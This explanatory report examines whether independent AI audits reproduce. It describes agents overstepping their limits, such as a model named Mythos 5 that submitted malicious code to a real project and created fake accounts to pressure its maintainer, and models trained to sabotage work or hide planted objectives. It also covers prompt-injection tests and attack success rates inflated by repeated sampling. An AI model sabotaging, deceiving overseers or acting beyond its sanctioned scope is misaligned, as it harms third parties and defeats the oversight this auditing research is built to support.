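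Singapore ran the main tests itself, and the other institutes translated tasks and graded the results. The English figures should therefore be the same everywhere, but the larger model's English pass rate is 57.1% in Canada's chapter, 59.53% in South Korea's and 60% in France's, a gap of only four or five tasks. The pass rates differ more for the smaller model on the 25 innocent English tasks, which have no planted instruction. Japan reports 28% (seven tasks) and Australia 12% (three tasks). Japan warns that its model labels may not match the main report's, but most of its other English figures are close to Australia's, so both countries probably mean the same model.

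The difference may come from how the institutes treated technical failures. Australia attributes its low figure mainly to tools that the agent failed to operate. Seah and colleagues also found that some graders readily marked unclear cases "not applicable", while others forced them into pass or fail.

Comparisons between languages are even less reliable, because different people graded different languages. The larger model passed all 13 fraud tasks with planted instructions in Kiswahili, which Kenya's institute graded, but only one of the 13 in Mandarin, which Australia's team graded. The model may have behaved that differently, a translation may have broken a tool, or the graders may have interpreted the rule differently. South Korea's comparison is more convincing, because its institute graded the Korean results and helped check the English grades. Of 239 pairs of matching results, 50 passed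 in English and failed in Korean, while nine did the reverse.

The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. Canada's graders found that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task and then broke down because a tool failed. The graders expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their tool use improves. The rule counted a half-finished harmful task as a failure, so the pass rate doesn't distinguish an agent that couldn't finish from one that started and then refused to continue.

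### Model judges against human graders

Two more models graded every record of what the agents had done. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports averages of about 23% and 28%. If the human graders and a model each passed about 35% of the records, roughly the overall pass rate, 23% disagreement would mean a kappa of about 0.5.

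Some of the judges' mistakes were obvious. One task told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified it as innocent. In another case, a judge noted that the agent had begun the task but still recorded an "outright refusal". Other disagreements between the judges and people were closer to a difference of opinion. When an agent started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for having started, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

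In most languages, the model judges were more lenient than people, but an audit team couldn't correct for this by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the judges were sometimes stricter. In Japan's comparison of the English results, people passed 28% of one agent's innocent tasks and a model judge passed 72%. On leak tasks with planted instructions, people passed 84% of the other agent's records and the same judge passed 28%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a judge's total could look believable even if a large share of its individual verdicts were wrong.

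France's institute found one avoidable cause. The instructions had the judge identify the type of task before grading it, although the organisers already knew the type, so the institute wrote a version without this step. The human grades are an imperfect standard too. Singapore kept the judges' grades off the main grading sheet to avoid influencing the human graders, but they could still consult them. Any who did probably agreed with the judges more often than they would have otherwise.

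### Settings and repeated attempts

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench, a set of 40 difficult puzzles, and InterCode, a set of 79 easier ones. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string of text, for example by breaking a code. The agents made ten attempts at each puzzle, with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

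Most of the changes mattered little compared with the choice of puzzles. In the main statistical analysis, neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect. Doubling Model E's token limit produced almost no extra successes on Cybench, even though the model had run out of tokens in 81% of its failed attempts. The agent had mostly been repeating itself. These results are hard to generalize to other tests. A prompt with written reasoning was associated with a much higher score on the pilot's reading test, but extra instructions to reason slightly lowered Model E's scores on InterCode.

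Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 did affect Model E, which tried more than twice as many distinct commands on InterCode while its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F was less affected because its settings also restricted it to the likeliest next words, while Model E's did not. Two teams could both write "temperature 1.0" on their session sheets and still be testing under quite different conditions if their other sampling settings differed.

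The report's detailed analyses show that Model E got worse at higher temperatures, but its closing list of findings mistakenly names Model F, and UK AISI repeats the list in its summary. Someone who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model. The error is easy to spot in the full report, which includes the underlying results.

Results on individual puzzles often changed between attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles (57%) on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did so on 39 (49%). Suppose two teams each run Model F once on every puzzle, and it has an even chance of solving each of those 45. Their totals would typically differ by about four puzzles, or five percentage points, which is close to the gap that led the pilot's institutes to look for errors. But their results would differ on 22 or 23 individual puzzles. The real chances weren't all even,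 so the true disagreement would be smaller, but the teams' lists of solved puzzles would still match much less well than their totals. This is a problem for exploratory audits, which mainly produce lists of faults.

The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were hardly better than five. The main results in the fraud and leakage strand came from a single run of each model in each language, so small differences in those results mean little.

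Teams also have to decide how to score repeated attempts. If an agent solves a puzzle in three of ten attempts, its average score is 30%, but the puzzle counts as solved under pass@10, which requires at least one success in ten attempts. Pass@10 suits a security test, since an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. The average is better for the benefits chatbot, because most claimants will ask their question once and act on the answer.

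### Faults in the test itself

The instructions for one InterCode puzzle told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". This error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle depended on an internet file that opened normally in a web browser but that the test computers couldn't reach, and both models failed all ten attempts.

Error messages in the logs suggested such problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. A separate scan by a language model flagged failed internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard puzzles and in very few easy ones. The researchers had defined hard puzzles as those the models solved less than half the time, so some may have counted as hard because they were broken. Seah and colleagues note that the affected puzzles still had other solutions, which a more capable model would probably have found,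 but they accept that the scores may be too low.

If several institutes run the same faulty test on identical computers, they will all get the same wrong result, so their agreement doesn't show that the test is sound. Someone has to read the failed attempts and check whether the task could have been solved.

The third exercise appears to be the network's latest. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports on the network's meeting in Seoul. It covers the network's first guidance on best practice and plans for further work on agents, but mentions no fourth joint test.

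### Twenty-nine teams and one set of data

The institutes mostly disagreed about how to produce and grade the evidence. Sharing every transcript and grade would remove those disagreements, but teams can still analyse the same evidence differently. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) tested how much this matters. They gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Two people had already rated each player's skin tone from photographs, so the teams didn't have to make that judgement.

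The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. Most estimates were closer together than this range suggests, with 26 of the 29 between 0.89 and 1.48, and the highest was so imprecise that its 95% interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66. But someone who read only one team's report would still have had nearly a one in three chance of reading that there was no clear link.

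Differences in skill or prior belief don't account for the variation. Results differed about as much among teams with more statistical expertise as among the others, and analyses that other teams rated highly varied as much as those they rated poorly. Team leaders' initial beliefs were not significantly related to what their teams found.

The teams adjusted for different things, such as a player's position, age or club, and used 21 different combinations. Three teams adjusted for none of these. Part of the trouble was probably that the question can mean two things. A simple comparison can show whether dark-skinned players get more red cards. But to find out whether referees treat them differently in the same situation, a team has to adjust for things like position, because defenders may commit more fouls than strikers.

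Several teams had adjusted for a player's club or league, a choice somewhere between an error and a matter of opinion. The data listed only his current club and league, but his red cards came from his whole career. After a team leader noticed that this might explain why some teams found no link, the organisers asked the ten teams concerned to rerun their analyses without those variables and let each team decide which version to submit.

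Pre-registration would not have solved the problem, as Silberzahn and colleagues say themselves, because 29 honest teams could have registered 29 different methods.

The problem extends beyond football. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (April 2026) reports that at least five people independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, though that is a strict test of a match.

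An audit that shares all its evidence should do better than this, because counting failures involves fewer choices than estimating the effect of skin tone. But some choices remain. Both graders failed 51 of Team A's 150 helpline answers, and only the caseworker failed another six. Suppose ten of the 150 were refusals, which both graders passed. Team A kept refusals in its sample, but a second team could reasonably leave them out because they give no advice. The same transcripts and grades could then produce four different failure rates, depending on whether a team includes refusals and whether it counts the six answers that only the caseworker failed.

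| | Refusals kept in | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that both graders counted | 51 of 150 (34%) | 51 of 140 (36%) |
| Failures that the caseworker counted | 57 of 150 (38%) | 57 of 140 (41%) |

Team A should publish all four and say which one it registered in advance. Otherwise, the company could quote 34% and the charity 41%, and each could accuse the other of distorting the evidence.

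This kind of variation affects broad conclusions less than exact figures. By the end of the football project, 78% of the analysts agreed that there was a positive link of unknown cause, although their estimates still differed. Similarly, a second team that calculates a 41% failure rate from Team A's file has confirmed that the chatbot fails more than a third of the helpline's questions. But if the state agency's contract allows a failure rate of up to 40%, the two teams have reached opposite verdicts.

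## When several teams search the same model freely

The institutes in the joint tests started from the same questions, but Teams A and B chose their own. If only one team reports a fault, the reason may be where it looked rather than how well it looked. To judge a free search, somebody has to know what there was to find. Researchers arrange this with an auditing game, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and other groups search for it without knowing what it is.

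### One planted objective and four teams

The 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues held at the AI company Anthropic. The organisers planted an objective in a model that concerned reward models, which are programs that imitate human judges and score a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on fake articles, memos and research abstracts about these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, and even new ones that appeared only in a news article in its prompt, so it had evidently acquired a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favour rather than 47 separate habits. The organisers also trained it to hide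 this tendency when questioned.

Four teams who knew none of this had up to three days. They could spend the first day investigating anything that looked concerning. The organisers would then show them one odd behaviour, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and ask what caused it and what else had the same cause. A team succeeded if it traced the behaviour to the reward-model mistakes and named more than 90% of the 52.

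| Team | Access | Method | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours | Found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Chat, prefills and sparse autoencoder | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefills, then keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 | Yes |
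| 4 | Programming interface only | Questioning the model | 14+ | 70+ | No |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a team that has them can examine the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder splits that activity into many "features", each tending to respond to one topic. An auditor using a prefill writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

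Team 1 was a single researcher, who gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features responded. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher reached one about reward-model mistakes, and the texts that activated it included the fake documents. Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its oddities, and eventually found a similar feature. Team 3 started the model's replies with a pretend private note about what not to mention. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study. It was about to search the data for those words when it found the documents through a fictional name that recurred in them.

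All three teams therefore solved the game by finding the same material, which made up about one in every 10,000 of the texts they were given, so their agreement is less impressive than three separate discoveries would be. Teams 1 and 2 also began as one team, which the organisers split on the first day because a member in New York found the documents before most colleagues in California were awake.

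### Why the fourth team failed

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never explained the poems, although it came close. It noticed that the model, when asked to rate its own sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) from 1 to 10, gave itself 8.5 on average. But the team couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each odd behaviour directly. The other teams could have checked this in the training data, which contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

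The task was still possible without the data. Team 3 found the Oxford study using only prefills, and when the organisers asked the model about that study by name, it listed all 52 mistakes. Team 4 never came across the name, so it had no reason to ask about the study.

Team 4 was the only team made up of people from outside Anthropic, and the teams also differed in size and background, so their results don't establish that data access decides whether an audit succeeds. Marks and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from four such teams. They gave Team 4 the access an outside auditor would typically have, and whether outsiders should get more is now a policy dispute.

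The tools are also hard to judge. Team 1's sparse autoencoder seemed decisive until the organisers found the same documents with an ordinary semantic search of the training data, using the researcher's sentence as the query. In some other cases, sparse autoencoders worked where that search failed.

The published account leaves out most of the steps that produced nothing useful. Two teams spent time on the model's apparent belief that the year was 2025, which had nothing to do with the planted objective, and some looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that it kept adding to answers. Omitting such steps makes the paper easier to read, but a second team would need them to repeat the search. The session sheet's list of abandoned leads is meant to record them.

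### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

A later Anthropic game included harmless models, so the auditor could make false accusations as well as miss faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without that training. An automated auditor called Petri ran the models through simulated conversations and tasks, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

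The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of sabotage above 97% and each harmless model one below 50%. Petri's scores and overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, Petri had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the overall report omitted it, and the average scores were no worse than the harmless models' scores. All five models misbehaved in minor ways, which hid the rare serious cases. The researcher found the serious cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

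The same could happen to Team A. If three conversations out of 2,000 include advice to cancel a claim, the average accuracy score will barely change, and a summary may leave them out.

The researcher had an easier job than most auditors because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did and the researcher knew what kind of fault to look for. The researcher was also the only auditor, so the game can't show whether a second would have reached the same verdicts. The search succeeded, but the researcher never tried giving a model opening words to continue. When given "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

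### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer the second time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human players with an investigator agent, a language model that questions another model and follows up what it finds. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a bias toward Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

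The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent could use | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
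| Chat and automated prefills | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes. In the last three rows, another model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results to the agent. For user messages, the target wrote what a user might say next, and for text completion, it continued plain text outside the chat format. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. It often ignored useful tools. For example, it never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

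The averages hide large differences between faults. With chat alone, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, the figures were 37 and 41. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Two runs with the same autoencoder setup could therefore easily lead to different conclusions about whether the model has the fault, and a single failed search is poor evidence that a fault is absent.

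Reading somebody else's findings also changed the search. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from them. Human auditors may well do the same. If Team B is replicating Team A's audit, it should finish its own search before it reads Team A's report.

The scoring was generous because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. *AuditBench* therefore measures how often a search includes the right answer, but not how well the investigator can identify it. A state agency could do little with a list of ten accusations against its chatbot if at most one was known to be true.

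### What a planted flaw cannot show

*AuditBench* gives a good reason not to assume that an agent that finds 35% of planted faults in these games would find 35% of natural ones in a real audit. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The difference came from how the researchers had planted the behaviours and trained the models to hide them. Nobody knows which group is more like a model whose faults arose by accident.

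Natural faults may leave fewer traces than planted ones. Marks and colleagues' model learned its objective from documents that stated it, and three teams won by finding those documents. But thousands of ordinary pages that give the federal limit and omit the state rules could lead a benefits chatbot to discourage people with savings, and its training data probably wouldn't include a document saying it should. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small part of a model, which may make its faults easier to find.

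Players in a game also know there may be a planted fault, and the organisers know what counts as finding it, whereas Team A doesn't know how many faults its chatbot has or when it has searched enough. An agent in a game can even get no credit for reporting a real flaw in the original model, because nobody planted it.

The three experiments also share several authors and all come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. Other laboratories might plant different faults and search for them differently.

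Planted faults are more useful for exposing a weak method. If a search misses a planted fault, its failure to find similar faults is weak evidence that there are none. Even in a small audit, the company could set up a copy of the chatbot with a secret instruction never to mention state rules, and mix it in with the ordinary version. If Team B couldn't tell which was which, the charity would have reason to give little weight to the team's finding that the chatbot is reliable on the rules.

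### How instructions steer the search

The organisers of a game tell each team what sort of thing to look for, whereas in a real audit whoever writes the charter decides this. The red-teaming experiment by Feffer and colleagues, described earlier, gives an idea of how much the wording matters.

The effects were modest. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.3% with the broadest descriptions of harm to 16.1% with moderately specific ones, then rose to 17.3% with the most specific. That rise came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific, so the middle level isn't always the one for auditors to avoid. On one well-guarded model, naming ricin production seems to have triggered refusals that a vaguer request avoided.

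The gaps were wider for examples (21.7% with, 14.4% without) and for explicit definitions of harm (15.1% with, 18.7% without). These comparisons are weaker evidence because the original instructions that had examples may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The choice of subject mattered more than these details. Changing the area of harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model changed them by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the designers of an exercise largely decide its coverage, and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms it didn't cover.

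The experiment counted successful attacks, not different faults, so it doesn't show directly how much two teams' lists would differ. But the point about coverage applies to Teams A and B, whose shared charter is about lost benefits. Neither team has any reason to check whether the chatbot reveals one claimant's details to another, and their agreement on everything else wouldn't make such a leak less likely.

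### Two investigations of one incident

Outside the games, two organisations rarely publish separate investigations of the same behaviour. Two did in October 2026, after a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was supposed to be attacking a simulated network, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

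The two investigations differed in the evidence they used. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 runs of the test. It finds unsanctioned actions, meaning actions beyond the test's intended scope, in nine runs, one of which it examines in depth. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the most serious run, then adds new evidence from simulations.

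They first replayed that run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Before each replay, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

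They then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios and tracked how far each went along a scale from investigating an outsider to delivering malicious code. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

The institute's criteria also covered the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. All the invalid arguments they saw supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a pattern the researchers call "motivated reasoning". Another team could accept every transcript and still dispute that label, because it depends on which arguments count as clearly invalid.

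XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain it, as could awareness of being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't choose between the two. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. More simulations of the same kind can't resolve this, because newer models could recognise those too.

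The institute's two methods also produced different results for GPT-5.5, which often continued the attack in the replays but never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios. When it stopped, it mostly cited practical obstacles, which Mythos 5 had already overcome by the point where the replays began. An auditor who used only one of these methods would have reported the model as dangerous or safe depending on the method.

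AISI describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two groups discussed their findings while they worked and used transcripts from the same test. Their agreement suggests that the findings are reproducible, but it isn't a replication. They also had different interests, since AISI ran the test with internet access switched on and Anthropic built the model.

They also shared tools. The institute ran its scenarios with a version of Petri, which Anthropic's researchers helped develop and the company uses in its own audits. Anthropic's Opus 5 played the auditor and was also one of the eight models under test. The institute could easily miss whatever Petri or Opus 5 tends to miss. It is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for a third review.

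### Estimating what both teams missed

If two teams search independently, the overlap between their lists gives some information about how many faults both missed. Biologists use the same idea to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose Team A finds 12 problems, Team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team B found six of Team A's 12, or half. If it finds half of all problems, and that half is 10, there must be 20:

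estimated total = A's problems × B's problems / shared problems = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Suppose Team A finds 12 problems and Team B finds 10, with six in common. Team B found half of Team A's list, so we estimate that its 10 problems are half of the total, which would be 20. The two lists contain 16 different problems, so about four remain unseen. If the teams shared only two problems, Team B would have found a sixth of Team A's list, and the estimated total would rise to 60.

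| Problems on both lists | Estimated total | Found by either team | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 0 | No estimate | 22 | Unknown |

With counts this small, chance strongly affects the estimates. A standard correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which lowers the estimates of 20 and 60 to about 19 and 47. The usual 95% range then extends up to about 25 in the first case and 82 in the second.

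The formula also relies on three assumptions, and AI audits can easily break all of them.

The first is that the teams are independent, meaning that Team A finding a problem doesn't change the chance that Team B finds it. If Team B has read Team A's report, or both use the same automated auditor, they will share more problems and the estimate will be too low. In the game with four teams, the three winners' lists of reward-model mistakes must have been almost identical, because all three took them from the same documents. That overlap is not evidence of how many other faults the model has. Dividing up the work makes the estimate too high. If Team A covers eligibility and Team B covers contact details, they may find no problems in common, even if the chatbot has few problems.

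The formula also assumes that all problems are equally easy to find. Suppose the chatbot has 10 obvious faults that each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 obscure ones that each team has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 11.5 faults (9 obvious and 2.5 obscure), and the lists share about 8.2. The estimate is 11.5 × 11.5 / 8.2, or about 16, but the real total is 60. The teams would think they had found nearly everything, but they would have missed about 45 faults. Such uneven odds are plausible, since the agent in *AuditBench* found one behaviour in 94% of runs and another in 27%.

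Lastly, somebody has to decide when two findings are the same. Team A might write that the chatbot omits state savings rules, and Team B that it discourages eligible people from applying. Counting these as one shared problem instead of two could lower the estimate from 24 to 20. The reward-model game had one hidden objective and 52 behaviours that followed from it, so a team could fairly report one problem or 52. If one team listed the cause and the other listed the behaviours, a strict comparison might find no overlap.

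Someone from neither team should decide which findings match, using the transcripts, before anyone calculates a total. The teams can then publish one estimate based on strict matching and another based on loose matching. If the company fixes one fault and another disappears too, that is good evidence that the two had the same cause.

False alarms also inflate the estimate, because the other team is unlikely to report the same ones. If two of Team A's 12 problems and two of Team B's 10 are false alarms, and none of the four was on both lists, removing them lowers the estimate from 20 to 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13. The teams should therefore check every finding before they count it.

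Even with good matching, a large overlap is weak evidence that few problems remain, since shared tools and obvious faults can also produce a large overlap. A small overlap is a more useful warning if the teams had the same charter and covered the same topics. Teams A and B would do best to treat 20 as a likely minimum for the kinds of problem their charter covers.

### Repeated runs and shared blind spots

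Automated auditors seem to offer an easy way to get many independent lists of faults. An audit team can save an agent's instructions, model version and tools, run it again on the same target and count how often it finds each fault. Human auditors can't repeat their own search this way. Repeated runs make exploration repeatable in a useful sense, because readers learn that a search finds a fault in eight of 16 runs, not just that one run succeeded.

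But 16 runs of one agent are more like one team working for longer than like 16 teams. Suppose each run has a one in 16 chance of finding a certain fault. Sixteen runs then have a 64% chance of finding it, and 48 runs have about a 95% chance. If the agent's instructions never lead it to the right topic, though, a thousand runs will all miss the fault.

The experiments show signs of such blind spots. Petri's standard starting instructions concentrate on a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many of which give the model a chance to commit sabotage, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the instructions weren't meant to cover every kind of concern. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, no additional tool improved the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, so changing the tools is evidently not always enough. All these runs used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator,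 so we can't tell from them whether a different model would have noticed other things.

A search can also miss something because nobody included the right material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for earlier cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts that it believed could have involved internet access and found three incidents. The automated search that chose those transcripts had missed a set, which staff noticed only while gathering material to share with METR. That set contained a fourth incident, which even a more careful scan of the original 141,000 could not have found.

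Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. That is reassuring about incidents of this kind, but Anthropic still chose what to look for and used its own model to find it.

Varying the starting instructions and the auditors would help more than adding runs. Team A's caseworker could write 50 instructions about claimants' situations, and Team B's software testers could write 50 about ways chatbots go wrong. Each team could then run both sets on its own automated auditor, with the two auditors using investigator models from different companies. If both auditors find the invented telephone numbers with Team B's instructions and neither does with Team A's, the teams will know that the instructions caused the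 difference. If only one auditor finds the numbers, whichever instructions it has, the other consistently misses them, and running it again is unlikely to help.

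## What must match before two audits can be compared

Teams A and B searched the same chatbot, so unless the company changed it between the audits, every difference between their reports comes from the audits. But buyers usually want to compare different systems. Suppose a rival company offers the state agency its own benefits chatbot, and the agency hires Team B to audit it. Team B reports six problems, whereas Team A reported 12 in the first chatbot, and the agency wants to know whether this means the rival's chatbot is safer.

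### Two conditions for a fair comparison

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues explain what would justify such a conclusion. They focus on attack success rates, which measure how often testers get a model to do something forbidden, but extend the argument to other kinds of test.

In an imaginary medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The figures accurately describe those patients, but to call the new treatment better, the researchers must also generalise to patients outside the trial and accept three-year survival as a fair measure of "better". Claiming that one AI system is safer than another requires the same two steps, so the comparison depends on the underlying quantities that the two percentages estimate.

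The quantities must be alike enough to compare, a condition Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail it. Each percentage must also be a sound measurement of its quantity, which they call measurement validity. A bigger sample narrows the margin of error but can't make up for failing either condition.

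To check for conceptual coherence, a reader needs to know what counts as a success, which requests the test represents, what conditions the testers worked under, and how they combined repeated attempts into one result. Team A's plan for its confirmatory phase specifies all four. The counts of 12 and six problems can't be checked this way, because neither team drew its exploratory questions from a defined population.

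### How the same system can score 2% or 64%

The rule for combining attempts can greatly change a result. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. One team could correctly report 2% and another 64% for the same attack on the same system.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch like this in a published study. The study's researchers reported that their attack, which varied the model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an established method. The established method's result came from one response per request. For their own attack, the researchers collected 392 responses per request (eight at each of 49 settings) and had a program choose the most promising one. If each response has even a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed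 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran a similar experiment. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. They also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and repeated each one 50 times at a high temperature on one of that study's safest models, without using any attack technique. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once, compared with 88% for the best of the study's 17 attack methods. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the sophisticated methods' apparent success could have come from trying many times.

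An auditor can't always convert between a success rate per attempt and a success rate over 50 attempts. The calculation above assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of success. If instead two requests in 100 always succeed and the other 98 never do, the rate is 2% after one attempt each and still 2% after 50. An average of 2% per attempt is compatible with anything from 2% to 64% over 50 attempts, and an auditor needs the results for each request to narrow that range. Chouldechova and colleagues note that such mismatches are often impossible to fix afterwards unless the original team kept very detailed logs.

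Both kinds of rate have their uses, but the agency needs the same kind for both chatbots.

### Faulty questions and uneven grading

Two rates with identical definitions can still be poor measurements if the requests don't represent what the test is supposed to cover. The 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers such requests gets a worse safety score without doing anything unsafe.

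Graders can also make different mistakes on different systems. If a system's true failure rate is *f*, the rate that a grader reports will on average be:

reported rate = (share of bad answers caught × *f*) + (share of good answers wrongly failed × (1 − *f*))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the grader caught 76% of the first system's bad answers and wrongly failed 16% of its good ones, but caught 90% of the second system's bad answers and wrongly failed 30% of its good ones.

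Real systems can cause such errors. One group of researchers found that two automated graders often marked a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the agency's case, the rival chatbot might end every answer with "rules vary by state", and a grader model could reward that sentence even when the rest of the answer would discourage an eligible person. The agency should therefore have people check the grader separately on each chatbot's answers, since a single accuracy figure could hide a difference between the two.

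### What it means to find nothing

In its original report, Team B called the first chatbot reliable on the rules after looking for errors and finding none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence such a null result provides.

If a system causes harm in one conversation in 1,000, a test with 520 independent prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark) would find no harm 59% of the time (0.999^520). If the rate were one in 100, the test would find no harm only about 0.5% of the time. Finding no harm in a test of this size is therefore strong evidence against a common fault but very weak evidence against a rare one.

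If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), with 95% confidence.

| Clean answers | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 520 | 0.6% |

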